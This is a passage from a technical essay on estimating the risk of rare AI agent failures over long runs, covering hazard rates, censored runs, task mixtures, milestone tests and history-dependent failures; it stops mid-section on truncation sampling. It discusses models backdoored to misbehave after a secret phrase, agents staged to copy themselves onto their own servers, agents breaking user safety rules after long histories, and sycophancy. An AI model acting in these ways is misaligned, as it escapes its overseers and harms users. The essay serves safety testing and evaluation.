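The reply is persuasive only for failures that come in degrees. If someone has trained a model to misbehave only after an exact secret phrase, its answers to all other queries may show no sign of this, and one would expect the tail to look smooth anyway. A tester therefore can't tell from how well the line fits which kind of failure a model has. Jones and colleagues propose to keep measuring elicitation probabilities after release and to refit the line as new queries come in. This could give timely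 warning of a failure that comes in degrees. With the file format, there would be no warning before the first query that contains it, and the model has an even chance of failing on that query.

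## How does a failure rate per step turn into the risk of a whole run?

An agent may take thousands of steps in one run, and any of them could fail. If every step has the same hazard h, a run of n steps contains no failure with probability (1 − h)^n. At a hazard of one in a million, a 5,000-step run fails with probability 0.5%. Across a thousand such runs, or five million steps, the chance of at least one failure is 99.3%. The hazard would have to be about one in a hundred million to bring that chance down to 5%.

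Real hazards probably vary from step to step. The chance of no failure is then the product (1 − h₁)(1 − h₂)…(1 − hₙ), which is close to exp(−(h₁ + h₂ + … + hₙ)) when the hazards are small. This holds even if the steps are not independent, because each hazard is the chance of failure at that step given that nothing has failed so far. The risk of the whole run therefore depends on the sum of the hazards, so a run of 5,000 steps with a hazard of one in a million each is about as likely to fail as a run with one step at 0.5% and 4,999 at zero.

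The risk of a longer run depends on whether the hazard, the failure rate per step, stays constant. Suppose 1,000 runs of 5,000 steps produce no failures, so the rule of three gives an upper bound of 0.3% per run. With a constant hazard, the upper bound for a run of 50,000 steps is about 3%. But if the hazard can change during a run, the test gives no bound on the risk after step 5,000.

### Runs that end before they fail

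A survival curve shows, for each step, the share of runs that have not failed by that step. The curve is harder to draw when runs end before they fail, and most do, because the agent finishes its task, reaches a step limit or crashes for an unrelated reason. Statisticians call these runs censored. The tester knows that a censored run did not fail while it lasted, but not when it would have failed if it had continued.

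Suppose 1,000 runs start and ten fail in the first 100 steps. Another 500 then finish their tasks. Of the 490 that continue, ten fail in the next 100 steps and the rest survive. Dividing 20 failures by 1,000 runs gives 2%. That is correct for this mix of short and long runs, but too low for a run of 200 steps, because half the runs finished before the second 100. Leaving out the 500 finished runs gives 20 in 500, or 4%, which is too high because it ignores the steps those runs completed without failing.

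The Kaplan–Meier method counts every run for as long as it lasted. It multiplies the share of runs that survived the first part, 990 in 1,000, by the share of continuing runs that survived the second, 480 in 490. This gives 97.0%, so a 200-step run has a 3.0% risk of failure. The method assumes that the runs that ended early would have been as safe as those that continued. If a monitor stops runs that look suspicious, the remaining runs are safer, and the method will underestimate the risk.

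*Evaluation of Multi-Turn Consistency in LLM Agents* (Bogdanov, Manakina and Lung, 2026) plots such curves for 84,540 runs of eight models in a version of the marshmallow test. At each of 20 steps, the agent could take a small reward, which ended the run, or wait for a larger one. The rules allowed both choices, so the test measures consistency, not misbehaviour. In roughly five runs in six, the agent never took the small reward, and these runs count as censored at step 20.

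Pooled across all models and instructions, the hazard of taking the reward was 6.2% at the first step and averaged well under 1% after that. The hazard varied by model, staying nearly flat for GPT-4o-mini and Claude 3 Haiku, starting high for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, and peaking twice for Llama-3.1-8B. Telling a model to play a child instead of an adult multiplied its odds of taking the reward at any given step by 8.65.

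### A falling average when no run gets safer

Pooling runs can produce a hazard that falls from step to step even if the hazard within each run is constant. Suppose half of an agent's tasks have a hazard of 0.1 at every step and the other half have 0.001.

| Steps survived | Share of remaining runs on the dangerous tasks | Average hazard at the next step |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0.0505 |
| 10 | 26% | 0.0268 |
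| 20 | 11% | 0.0119 |
| 50 | 0.5% | 0.0015 |
| 100 | 0.003% | 0.0010 |

The average hazard falls by a factor of 50 because runs on the dangerous tasks fail early and drop out. An operator who sees a run survive 50 steps can be more confident about it, since it is almost certainly on one of the safer tasks, but surviving those steps did not make it safer. If the operator then gives the agent a new task from the same mix, the average hazard returns to 0.0505.

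Treating an average hazard as constant can overstate or understate the risk of failure. A constant hazard of 0.0505 would make 99.4% of runs fail within 100 steps, but the true figure is 55%. If a tester instead lets runs go on for up to 100 steps and divides the number of failures by the total number of steps, the estimated hazard is about 0.01. That implies that 10% of ten-step runs fail, but the true figure is 33%.

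The same can happen when failures are rare overall. Suppose one task in 1,000 has a hazard of 0.1 per step and all others have a hazard of one in a million. The average hazard starts at about one in 10,000, but it falls because nearly every run on a dangerous task fails early, while the others continue at one in a million. In total, 0.6% of 5,000-step runs fail, compared with 40% if the average had stayed at its starting value.

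### Do agents have a half-life?

Researchers have disagreed over whether the hazard rate of AI agents falls as a task goes on. The data come from METR, which gives agents software and research tasks and records or estimates how long a skilled person would need for each. METR fits a curve to an agent's success at tasks of different lengths and reports the length at which the agent succeeds half the time, called the 50% time horizon.

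Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, found that a constant hazard per minute of human working time explained these data well. The chance of success would then fall exponentially with task length, and the 50% time horizon would be the agent's half-life. An agent with a half-life of one hour would complete half of all one-hour tasks and a quarter of all two-hour tasks. However far it had got in a task, it would have an even chance of lasting another hour's worth of work. One possible reason, given in Forethought's web version of the paper, is that a task consists of a series of steps, any of which could end the attempt.

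In February 2026, Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, withdrew the hypothesis. An analysis by Gus Hamilton had changed his mind. Hamilton fitted the Weibull distribution, in which the probability of surviving to time t is

exp(−(t/s)^k)

where s sets the time scale and k the shape. The hazard is constant if k is 1, falls over time if k is below 1 and rises if k is above 1. Ord reports that k was significantly below 1 for every model. It was around 0.6 for most of them and 0.37 for people doing the same tasks.

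The value of k makes little difference near the 50% horizon but a great deal further out. For an agent with a 50% horizon of one hour, the two versions imply these task lengths:

| Required success rate | Longest task if k = 1 | Longest task if k = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 52 seconds | 3 seconds |
| 80% | 19 minutes | 9 minutes |
| 50% | 1 hour | 1 hour |
| 10% | 3.3 hours | 7.4 hours |

METR's own curve, the log-logistic, fits slightly better than the Weibull, but the Weibull's 99% horizon is only a twentieth as long. Ord slightly prefers the Weibull because he finds it more plausible before seeing the data, and he concludes that nobody knows the 99% horizons with any confidence. For serious misbehaviour, a 99% success rate would often be far too low a standard, and the two curves differ even more at higher rates.

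### Running the same task twice

METR's curve compares different tasks, each at a single length. A falling hazard along it could therefore mean that each task becomes safer as the agent proceeds, or that the tasks differ, as in the mixture above. Ord mentioned the second possibility in a 2025 footnote. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, November 2026) proves that the curve can't distinguish between the two explanations.

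In Zhao's model, the hazard has the same shape for all tasks, with exponent k as before, but is multiplied by a difficulty factor Z that varies between tasks. METR's log-logistic curve gives a success probability of 1/(1 + (t/h)^β), where h is the 50% horizon and β sets how steeply success declines. Zhao shows that some distribution of Z reproduces this curve exactly whenever k is at least β. If β is 0.8, the same curve could come from tasks whose hazard falls slightly (k = 0.8), stays constant (k = 1) or rises in proportion to time (k = 2). More data on the curve would not distinguish these cases.

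A Weibull fit has the same limitation. A fitted k of 0.6 shows only that k within tasks is at least 0.6. Zhao simulated tasks with constant hazards and varied difficulty, and the Weibull fit gave a k of 0.53, which is easy to mistake for evidence of a falling hazard.

Running each task more than once adds the missing information. One run of a task of length t succeeds with probability exp(−Z(t/s)^k). Two independent runs both succeed with the square of that probability, which is

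exp(−2Z(t/s)^k) = exp(−Z(2^(1/k) × t/s)^k)

The right-hand side is the probability that a single run succeeds at a task of the same difficulty but 2^(1/k) times as long. If the hazard is constant, this factor is 2, because two half-hour runs face the same total hazard as one run of an hour. The factor is more than 2 if the hazard falls during a task and less than 2 if it rises. A tester can therefore estimate k by comparing how often pairs of runs both succeed with how often single runs succeed at longer tasks.

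The differences are not large. With β at 0.8 and tasks at the 50% horizon, both runs succeed 33% of the time if k is 0.8, 36% if k is 1 and 43% if k is 2. Zhao needed many tasks and repeated runs, which METR's public data provide.

In those data, no model's 95% confidence interval clearly indicated a falling hazard within tasks. For the five most capable models in METR's older data release, the intervals indicated a rising hazard. This result used only pairs of runs from different batches, since runs that start together may fail together because of a shared technical fault, which would look like a rising hazard. In the newer release, the same check indicated a rising hazard for three of the five models with enough data. When Zhao used all pairs of runs but only the tasks that people had actually been timed on, the check indicated a rising hazard for none of ten models.

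These results depend on assumptions that the data can't confirm. The runs of a task must be independent, and the difficulty factors must have the same distribution at every length. A two-hour task must also behave like a one-hour task that goes on for another hour. If difficulty grows faster than human working time, the estimate of k will exceed 1 even though no run becomes more dangerous as it proceeds. Distinguishing this from a hazard that rises during a run would require running shorter and longer versions of the same tasks several times each. Until then, the curves across tasks give no good reason to believe that agents' hazards fall during a task, but they don't establish a constant half-life either.

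### Do errors pile up faster than a constant hazard implies?

Studies that look at length more directly give conflicting answers. With a constant hazard, doubling the number of steps squares the success rate. *Beyond pass@1* (Khanal, Tao and Zhou, April 2026) reports a faster decline than this. The study tested ten open models on 396 tasks in software, web research and document processing, for 23,392 runs in all. It split the tasks into four groups by how long they take a person, from under five minutes to over two hours. With the standard agent set-up, average success fell from 76.3% on the shortest tasks to 59.8% and 50.5% on the next two groups, then rose slightly to 52.1% on the longest.

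Their evidence for a faster decline is mainly two comparisons. Qwen3 30B completed 75.8% of the short tasks. If a long task is like four short ones, the model should have completed 33.0% of the long tasks, but it completed 22.2%. Mistral Nemo completed 53.5% of the short tasks. If a medium task is like two short ones, it should have completed 28.6% of the medium tasks, but it completed 12.1%.

The other models don't show a consistent pattern. The same fourfold rule, which assumes a geometric decline, underestimates the long-task success rates that Khanal and colleagues publish for eight of the ten models. Mistral Small completed 62.6% of the long tasks, while the rule gives 30%. The multiples of two and four are also assumptions, and each group contains different tasks. Scores for partly completed work fell from 0.90 to 0.44 in software but hardly at all in document processing, which suggests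 that the kind of task mattered at least as much as its length.

Khanal and colleagues think that errors make further errors more likely, and point out that a larger share of runs fail before completing the first subtask when the task is long. For GLM-4.5 Air, that share rose from 1% on the shortest tasks to 25% on the longest. But these runs had little time to accumulate errors, so the increase could just as well mean that the longer tasks were harder from the start.

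Mittal, in *How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (September 2026), controlled difficulty better by lengthening the same kinds of artificial task. Nine models had to update account balances, follow a variable through many reassignments, edit a string, and use a tool to follow a hidden chain of nodes. Across 10,664 runs, a geometric decline fitted best in 28 of the 36 combinations of model and task.

That doesn't establish a constant hazard either, because the only alternatives were a straight line and a sudden drop. On the hidden chain, the task most like an agent's work, success often declined much faster than geometrically. Qwen2.5-72B succeeded in all runs with two or four steps and in 87% of those with eight. A geometric decline that reached 87% at eight steps would reach about 76% at 16, but the model succeeded in only 13% of runs of that length.

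Mittal also reports that average accuracy per step fell from 0.58 in the first third of long runs to 0.44 in the last third, and interprets this as a rising hazard. But the hazard is the chance of an error at a given step among runs with no earlier error. Mittal's average appears to include runs that had already gone wrong, which Mittal notes rarely recovered. If so, accuracy would fall over a run even if the hazard stayed constant. Measuring how earlier errors affect later steps requires an experiment in which the researcher controls what happened in the earlier steps.

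All these studies measure whether an agent gets its task right, not whether it misbehaves. An agent can complete its task but delete someone's data on the way, or get a sum wrong without harming anyone. As tasks get longer, agents may fail more often but misbehave less, because an agent that gets stuck early never reaches the steps where it could do damage. Testers therefore can't use these studies' decay curves to estimate the hazard of misbehaviour, and would have to measure it separately.

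### From clean milestones to a whole campaign

For some dangerous tasks, the agent completing the task counts as the failure. For example, to set up its own servers and copy itself there, an agent must complete several difficult stages in order. Complete successes are so rare that Phuong and colleagues at Google DeepMind divided such tasks into milestones, started the agent from a prepared state before each one, and recorded how often it passed. The agent often failed every attempt at a milestone.

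Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues ask in *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (October 2026) what such a clean record implies for an agent that keeps trying. They count each try at a single milestone as one attempt. The answer depends on how much progress the agent loses when an attempt is unsuccessful.

Suppose a task has four milestones, each with a pass probability of 1%, and the agent has 100 attempts. If every failed attempt sends it back to the beginning, it needs four passes in a row. Those four passes can end at any attempt from the 4th to the 100th, which makes 97 possibilities. Each has a probability of at most 0.01^4, so the total is about one in a million. If the agent keeps its progress after a failure, it needs only four passes anywhere among the 100 attempts, and the probability is 1.8%.

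Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues applied this to a published record in which two early Gemini models failed all ten trials at each of four milestones. They wanted 97.5% confidence that the agent has at most a 1% chance of completing the task. If the pass probability is 8.8% at every milestone, the probability of 40 failures in 40 trials is (1 − 0.088)^40, or about 2.5%. Among all pass probabilities that make the record at least this likely, setting all four to 8.8% gives the highest chance of passing every milestone, which is 0.088^4, or about 6 in 100,000.

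If an unsuccessful attempt erases all progress, the total stays just under 1% with 166 possible endings, so the record is enough to certify up to 169 attempts. A more exact computer-assisted calculation raises this limit to 185. If the agent keeps all its progress, the same record is enough to certify only ten attempts.

The gap widens as the agent gets more attempts. For a million attempts and a target risk of one in 10,000, the tester would need about 1,200 clean trials in total if the agent loses all its progress between attempts, and about 16 million if it keeps everything. If it keeps only part of its progress, the number is in between. A real agent can often save files, keep a stolen password or leave itself notes, so a tester who assumes that it always starts from nothing may greatly underestimate the risk.

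### When one hidden cause decides every attempt

The certificates also assume that the agent's chance of passing the next milestone is never higher than in the tests, whatever has happened so far. It isn't enough for this to hold on average. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues show why with an example in which an agent has two attempts in total to pass two milestones and keeps its progress. At the start of each campaign, a hidden variable is set to favourable with probability r. If it is favourable, every attempt succeeds; otherwise, every attempt fails. The variable could be whether a certain security hole is open, or whether the agent settles on a workable plan at the outset.

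If a tester starts a new campaign for each trial, the agent passes each milestone with probability r. Multiplying the two probabilities gives r² for the whole task, but the true probability is r. When r is 1%, the estimate is one in 10,000 and the true probability is one in 100. The estimate is wrong because multiplying assumes the milestones are independent, while the chance of passing the second rises from 1% to 100% once the agent has passed the first.

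If one hidden variable decided all four milestones, the record of 40 clean trials would still be compatible with a pass probability of 8.8%, and the agent would have that same chance of completing the task in just four attempts. No budget that allows the agent to complete the task would then meet the 1% target. A clean record cannot reveal this problem, because the tester needs at least one pass to see whether it makes the next more likely.

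The certificate can also fail if the agent finds a route that skips a milestone, improves with practice, or reaches a milestone in a better position than the one the testers prepared. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues cite earlier work that found milestone tests can underestimate how often agents complete whole tasks.

The hidden variable makes the runs a mixture, like the safe and dangerous tasks earlier, but here the mixture raises the risk. When a single bad step is enough for a failure, differences between runs concentrate the bad steps in a few runs, so long runs are less likely to fail than the average hazard at the first step would suggest. When a failure requires several unlikely steps, the same concentration makes them more likely to all occur in one run.

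## What happens when the chance of failure depends on the history?

The hazards of a long run determine its risk even if its steps influence one another, but each hazard must be conditioned on everything that happened before it. Testers rarely know hazards in that much detail. They usually give a run a label such as "safe so far" and apply the failure rate they measured on other runs with that label. This works only under the Markov assumption that the label captures everything in the past that affects what comes next.

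### What the state has to include

Let X_t be the state at step t. The process is Markov if

P(X_{t+1} | X_t, X_{t−1}, …, X_0) = P(X_{t+1} | X_t)

In words, once you know the current state, knowing how the system got there doesn't improve your prediction.

Whether a system is Markov depends on what the analyst calls the state. A language model with fixed weights is Markov if the state is its whole context, because the probabilities of the next token depend only on that text. Gumaan (2026), in *Feedback That Backfires*, treats an agent's choice of action in the same way. But what an agent's tools return also depends on things outside the context, so the agent's state must include its files, stored memories and anything else that affects the tools' responses. History still matters, but only through its effect on the state.

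But the context usually grows with every turn, so the same full state almost never occurs twice, and analysts can't count how often it leads to failure. They therefore group many states under one label. The sequence of labels is still Markov if all states with the same label have the same probability of moving to each label. Two agents both labeled "safe so far" probably don't meet this condition if only one of them has an administrator's password in its context.

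### Two states that both look safe

Suppose an agent that has not failed is in one of two states, A or B, and an observer can't tell which. Every run starts in A. In A, the agent fails with probability 10^-6 per turn and moves to B with probability 10^-4. In B, it fails with probability 10^-2 per turn and never returns to A. The agent might enter B by writing a misunderstanding into its notes, for example.

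A tester runs many tests of ten turns each. By turn t, the agent has had t − 1 chances to move to B, so it is there with probability of about (t − 1) × 10^-4. Its probability of failing in that turn is therefore about

10^-6 + (t − 1) × 10^-4 × 10^-2 = t × 10^-6

Adding this up over ten turns gives (1 + 2 + … + 10) × 10^-6, or 5.5 × 10^-5 per test. A run of 10,000 turns is as long as 1,000 tests, so the tester predicts that the long run will fail with probability 1 − (1 − 5.5 × 10^-5)^1,000, or about 5%.

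In a real run of 10,000 turns, the agent leaves A with probability 1.01 × 10^-4 per turn, either by failing or by moving to B. The chance that it is still in A at the end is (1 − 1.01 × 10^-4)^10,000, or 36.4%. Once in B, it fails after 100 turns on average, so only 0.4% of runs end in B without a failure. The other 63% have failed, about twelve times as many as the tester predicted.

The prediction is wrong because it treats every block of ten turns as if it began in A. Among runs that have survived for several hundred turns, about 1% are in B, and they account for nearly all the failures. Longer tests capture more of this:

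| Length of each test | Predicted risk over 10,000 turns |
|---|---|
| 1 turn | 1% |
| 10 turns | 5% |
| 100 turns | 31% |
| 1,000 turns | 60% |
| 10,000 turns | 63% |

Running more ten-turn tests doesn't help. A hundred thousand of them would contain about five failures, and the 95% upper bound after five failures corresponds to a risk of 10% over 10,000 turns, far below the true risk. The average hazard here rises as a run goes on, whereas with a mixture of safe and dangerous tasks it falls.

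### How to test the assumption

One test of whether labels are Markov compares the rates measured over several turns with those implied by the one-turn rates. Suppose a model refuses 90% of requests that follow a refusal and 33% of requests that follow an answer. If the labels "refused" and "answered" are Markov, the chance of a refusal two turns after a refusal is 0.90 × 0.90 + 0.10 × 0.33, or 84%. The effect of the first label shrinks from 57 percentage points after one turn to 0.57², or 32 points, after two, and to 19 points after three. If the measured effect shrinks more slowly, the labels leave out something that persists across turns. In the example with A and B, the failure rate in the first turn implies a risk of 10^-5 over ten turns, but the actual risk is more than five times as high.

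The tester can also compare runs that have the same label but different histories. In the example, a run that is still safe after 1,000 turns has about a 0.1% chance of failing in the next ten turns, almost 20 times the chance for a new run. With real agents, runs that have gone on longer may also have harder tasks, so it is better to keep the task the same and change the history deliberately.

A third test is to fit a model with a longer memory, in which the next label depends on the last two or three labels, and see if it predicts new runs better. This takes a lot of data, because the number of possible histories doubles with every turn added and reaches 1,024 for ten turns. The test also can't distinguish A from B, since a run that hasn't failed has had the label "safe" at every turn. Only the number of turns or a more informative label could help tell them apart.

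All three tests need enough label changes, so a tester who has seen no failures can't apply them to the failure. The tester can apply them to a more common behavior, such as an agent opening files it doesn't need. Relying on the assumption for rare failures would be unwise if it doesn't hold for the common behavior, and it may still be wrong for the failures even if it does.

### Does one refusal make the next more likely?

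In *Old Habits Die Hard*, Simhi, Barez and colleagues (2026) fitted two-label models of this kind to conversations with three open language models. Using questions from six existing datasets, they built 100 conversations per language model and dataset. They labelled each answer by whether it showed one of three behaviours: hallucination (here, any wrong answer), refusal, or sycophancy (agreeing to please the user). The language models always chose the most probable token, so the rates reflect the choice of questions, not random sampling of answers.

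The first three numeric columns below are averages over the three models. The last column covers only Llama-3.1-8B and compares its answers to the same question after different histories.

| Behaviour and dataset | Chance if the last answer showed it | Chance if it did not | Difference, in points | Difference with the question held fixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hallucination, Natural Questions | 74% | 62% | 12 | 3 |
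| Hallucination, TriviaQA | 44% | 32% | 12 | 3 |
| Refusal, SORRY-Bench | 90% | 33% | 57 | 17 |
| Refusal, Do-Not-Answer | 89% | 30% | 59 | 5 |
| Sycophancy, user is right | 55% | 23% | 32 | 20 |
| Sycophancy, user is wrong | 25% | 11% | 14 | 13 |

The large differences for refusals probably overstate the effect of the history. Simhi and colleagues placed similar questions next to each other, and even a model with no memory would tend to refuse two similar requests in a row. When they shuffled the questions, the persistence largely disappeared. They think a change of topic weakens the influence of earlier answers, but shuffling also separated similar questions, which could explain the result just as well.

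The last column avoids this problem by holding the question fixed. Most of the differences are much smaller, but all six are positive. This is closer to evidence of causation, though the earlier questions varied along with the earlier answers, so either could have caused the differences.

None of these differences violates the Markov assumption, because a Markov process can depend on the last label. To test the assumption, Simhi and colleagues compared conversations in which the last two or three answers all showed a behaviour with conversations in which all but the earliest of those answers did. If the labels were Markov, the earliest answer would not affect the next one. Its effect was much smaller than that of the most recent answer, but still positive, so a model that uses only the last label leaves out useful information.

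The missing information could be in the model's context, or it could be in the topic, since several refusals in a row suggest that the user is in the middle of a series of harmful requests. The two-label model's forecasts for long conversations would be wrong either way. But if the topic is responsible, deleting the earlier refusals from the context won't change the next answer.

### Where long conversations end up

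Conversations between models can settle into patterns that the first few turns don't reveal. In *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations*, Ko and Geiping (2026) had pairs of models debate 20 controversial topics for 20 turns. They converted each reply into a list of 384 numbers representing its meaning and tracked how the numbers changed. When both debaters were copies of the same model, the debates began in a shared region but moved towards one characteristic of that model. Ko and Geiping call these regions attractor-like, by analogy with the states that physical systems settle into.

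Ko and Geiping's main measure of separation between the regions is weak evidence. It divides the average squared distance between two models' end points by the spread of one model's own end points, and they treat any value above 1 as a sign of separation. But two models with identically distributed end points would score 2, and four of the eight published scores are below 2. The better evidence is that selected debates ended in similar regions when they were repeated with three random seeds, and that the pattern remained when the opposing roles were removed.

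The researchers also paired different models, and where a model ended up depended on its partner. Claude Haiku tended to pull other models towards its own style, while GPT-4.1 nano was easily influenced. Because the researchers chose the partners, this is evidence that the partner caused the difference. But the evidence concerns style and opinions, and the study didn't measure how often a model leaves its region or misbehaves there.

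Ko and Geiping also describe a more dramatic case that Anthropic reported in 2025. In at least 90% of conversations between copies of Claude Opus 4, the models went from discussing philosophy to expressing gratitude, and then to exchanging mostly symbols. A test that covered only the philosophical opening would not have shown how these conversations usually end.

According to Ko and Geiping's summary, Lu and colleagues (2026) found that models also drift away from their usual assistant persona during long conversations with people, along a direction in their activations called the "Assistant Axis". The drift was most notable when the conversation turned to the model's own nature or when the user was emotionally vulnerable. As described, this is a correlation between the kind of conversation and the drift. It suggests that in two conversations of the same length, both labelled safe, the model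 may be at very different distances from its usual persona.

*Time-to-Inconsistency* (Li, Krishnan and Padman, 2025) measured how long models keep giving a correct answer under pressure. Nine models answered questions and then received up to eight follow-ups designed to make them change their answers, such as false claims or appeals to experts, for a total of 36,951 turns. The study modelled the hazard of the first wrong answer as a function of the conversation so far. The hazard was higher when the change from one prompt to the next was abrupt, and lower when the total change over the conversation was large.

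Both findings are correlations. Li and colleagues suggest that models adapt in conversations that survive several changes. Selection is another possible explanation, since these may be the conversations in which the model was surest of its answer from the start.

Liu, Zheng and colleagues tried to interrupt such drift in a small experiment (*A Prompt-Masked Pilot for History-Dependent Safety Degradation in Multi-Turn Conversational Agents*). They simulated nine users with unsupported beliefs and had each hold three 12-turn conversations. Periodically bringing the model back to the facts lowered its endorsement of the beliefs by 0.55 points on a scale from −1 to 4, compared with no intervention. A single safety instruction did about as well, so the experiment doesn't show that the reminders need to be repeated.

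### What a past mistake does to the next step

Agents that depart from the usual way of doing a task often do so several times in a row. In *Capable but Unreliable*, Lee (2026) studied recordings of 22 models attempting 108 tasks three times each. A tool counted as usual for a task if it appeared in more than half of the successful runs by other model families. Overall, 18.1% of calls were to unusual tools, and a call was 22.7 percentage points more likely to be unusual if the previous one was.

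Lee used 35,045 pairs of consecutive calls and compared calls within the same run, so lasting differences between models or tasks can't explain the result. But part of a task may require several unusual calls, such as reading three web pages in a row, even if none of them influences the next. Lee describes the drift as causal but acknowledges that the data are observational. And most calls to an unusual tool are not misbehaviour.

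A mistake may also go unnoticed for most of a run. In *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026) had a language model read 95 failed runs and identify where each went wrong. The median fault appeared 18% of the way through the run, and the median gap between the fault and its visible result was 67% of the run. During that gap, an observer might have labelled the run safe when it was already in something like state B. Because the study included only failed runs, it doesn't show how often agents recover from such faults.

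Experiments that insert mistakes into the history provide much better evidence of causation. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) gave models a number for each word in a list and asked them to keep a running total as new words arrived. They replaced the models' earlier answers with artificial ones and controlled what share were wrong. At turn 100, they checked only whether the model updated the previous total correctly, so an inherited error didn't count as a new one.

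The models became less accurate as the history contained more wrong answers. This was true even of models with more than 200 billion parameters, which made almost no mistakes at turn 100 when the history was correct. The exceptions were Qwen3 models that reason before answering, which stayed equally accurate even when all the earlier answers were wrong. Sinha and colleagues noticed that these models didn't refer to their earlier answers in their reasoning, though a different kind of task might require them to.

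*Pigeonholing* (2026) reports that performance fell by 10–42% after one mistake was inserted into the context and by 24–62% after five. More than 75% of the wrong answers that seven open models gave to multiple-choice science questions repeated a mistake from the context. *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (2026) found that inserted text harmed models' ability to carry a counter from step to step far more than their handling of the current item.

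Gumaan's experiment shows how a mistake can cause its own repetition. He inserted a failed tool call and its error message into the context of six small models, each with at most 1.7 billion parameters. The probability of that call, among four candidate actions, rose from 6% to 54%. He then replaced the error message with a neutral reply and found that the presence of the call itself accounted for 83% of the increase, so the models were mostly copying text from their context.

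Deleting the failed attempt and trying again, the obvious remedy, produced more repetition than any other method he tested. This restored the context that had led to the attempt, so a model that always picks the most probable token will make the same call again. Replacing the call with a description of what went wrong removed 76% of the effect.

*A GHOST in Long-Horizon Agents* (Shen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to measuring how history affects real misbehaviour. In its tests, a user gives an agent a safety rule, such as asking before it deletes any email, and later returns to the task. GPT-5.5 completed the task but broke the rule in 1.0% of cases when the history was short. After a long but harmless history, the rate was 12.4% if the user didn't repeat the rule and 1.0% if the user did. The researchers controlled both the length of the history and the reminder in 103 matched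 scenarios, so the results are causal evidence that both affect the failure rate. A tester who used only short histories would have underestimated the rate for long histories without a reminder by a factor of about twelve.

Repeated attempts can succeed less often than independence would imply even when the agent has no memory of earlier failures. Yang (2026), in *Why Retrying Fails*, examined a coding agent that solved 76.1% of tasks at the first attempt and 81.2% within three. With independent attempts, it would have solved 98.6% within three. Yang attributes the gap to failed attempts left in the context, which he calculates made errors at each step seven times as likely. But he chose this factor to match the 81.2%, so the match does not test the explanation. Another agent, which started afresh each time, solved 49.5% of tasks within five attempts, when independence would imply 86.7%.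 Yang attributes that gap to some tasks being harder than others, which could also explain much of the first gap.

### Which estimates remain valid

Direct sampling of full-length runs needs no Markov assumption, because it counts failures whatever led to them. It can also reveal more failures in the same number of turns. In the example with A and B, 16 runs of up to 10,000 turns would contain about ten failures and take about 100,000 turns in total, since failed runs stop early. If the tester used the same number of turns for ten-turn tests, there would be a 58% chance of seeing no failures.

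Splitting also remains valid if the tester saves and restores the full state. Suppose the tester divides a 10,000-turn run into blocks of ten turns, measures the share of runs that survive each block, and multiplies the shares. If each block starts from states saved at the end of the previous block, about 1% of the later starting states will be in B, and the result is the correct 63%. If each block starts from a new run, the result is 5%. Labels can still help the tester choose which runs to copy, since a poor choice doesn't bias the weighted ensemble method.

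Starting from a state the tester prepared, as in the milestone tests, is riskier because that state may lack the mistakes and forgotten instructions that agents accumulate during a run.

Importance sampling is valid too, because the token probabilities in its weights already take the full context into account.

Multiplying failure rates from short runs is not valid in general. Shen and colleagues prove that if the hazard is at least ε at each of n opportunities, regardless of history, the risk of any failure is at least 1 − (1 − ε)^n. The same reasoning gives an upper bound if the hazard never exceeds ε, but ε must then be at least as high as the hazard after the most dangerous history, not just the average hazard. In the example, the hazard in state B is 1%, so the upper bound over 10,000 turns is practically 100%.

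Short tests become useful again if the tester can recognise B. About 100,000 turns in A would contain ten moves to B, and 1,000 turns in B would contain ten failures. Those two rates are enough to calculate the 63%. The experiments with inserted histories suggest looking for such states in, for example, runs whose context contains an uncorrected mistake or a safety rule stated much earlier. A tester can measure how dangerous these states are by starting short runs from them, but needs long, ordinary runs to find out how often agents reach them.

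## What happens when the model or its surroundings change?

The estimates so far describe a system that stays the same throughout testing and use. In practice, operators rewrite system prompts, add tools and adjust sampling settings, and developers release new versions of the model.

### Two different landscapes

The word "landscape" has two meanings here. When the weights are fixed, it means the model's distribution of outputs, and a single run fails when it crosses a barrier.

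During training, the landscape is the loss surface. Each point on it is a complete set of weights, and the height at that point is the loss, which measures how badly the model does on its training data. Crossing a barrier on this surface turns one model into another. A model that gives a harmful answer in 1% of runs can still sit in a very deep valley.

### One model name, many failure rates

Even when the weights are fixed, sampling temperature affects the failure rate, by an amount that varies with the model and the type of failure. In *Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling*, Broadwater (2026) gave Gemma 3N E4B, a small open model, the same safety prompts 100 times each at three temperatures. The model failed in 5.5% of answers at temperature 0, 6.8% at 0.7 and 7.6% at 1.0.

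This increase is far smaller than the change in the earlier example, where halving the temperature made a failure 10,000 times rarer. One likely reason is that a few prompts on which the model nearly always fails dominate the average. In a related test of four models, Broadwater found failures concentrated in a small share of prompts, several of which produced a failure every time. The failure rate on the other prompts could have risen from one in 100,000 to one in 1,000 without visibly changing the average.

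In a similar case, *ToolFailBench* (2026), a test of how models use tools, reran the model QwQ-32B on 1,000 tasks with a temperature above 0. The model's main score barely changed, from 75.47% to 75.60%, while the number of runs stuck in repetition fell from 34 to 22. That drop could be chance, but even a real drop of that size would not have been visible in the main score.

Models also react differently to the same change in temperature. La Rosa (2026), in *Temperature Fragility and the Conditional Benefits of Truncation Sampling*, raised the temperature of thirteen open models from 0.7 to 1.3. On difficult multiple-choice questions, six models lost 17 to 38 percentage points of accuracy and the other seven lost at most 10. The six lost points mostly because their answers ran on to the length limit or never reached a conclusion. Llama-3.1-8B lost 38 points, while Hermes-3-8B, which has the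 same base model but different later training, lost 19. The study measured accuracy, not safety, but its results suggest that a temperature correction measured on one model may not apply even to a closely related one.

### How truncation closes some paths and opens others

Truncation rules such as top-p, which discard unlikely tokens, interact with temperature. Suppose four next tokens have probabilities of 90%, 6%, 3% and 1% at temperature 1, and only the third leads to a failure. With a threshold of 0.95, top-p keeps only the first two, which total 96%, so the failure cannot occur.

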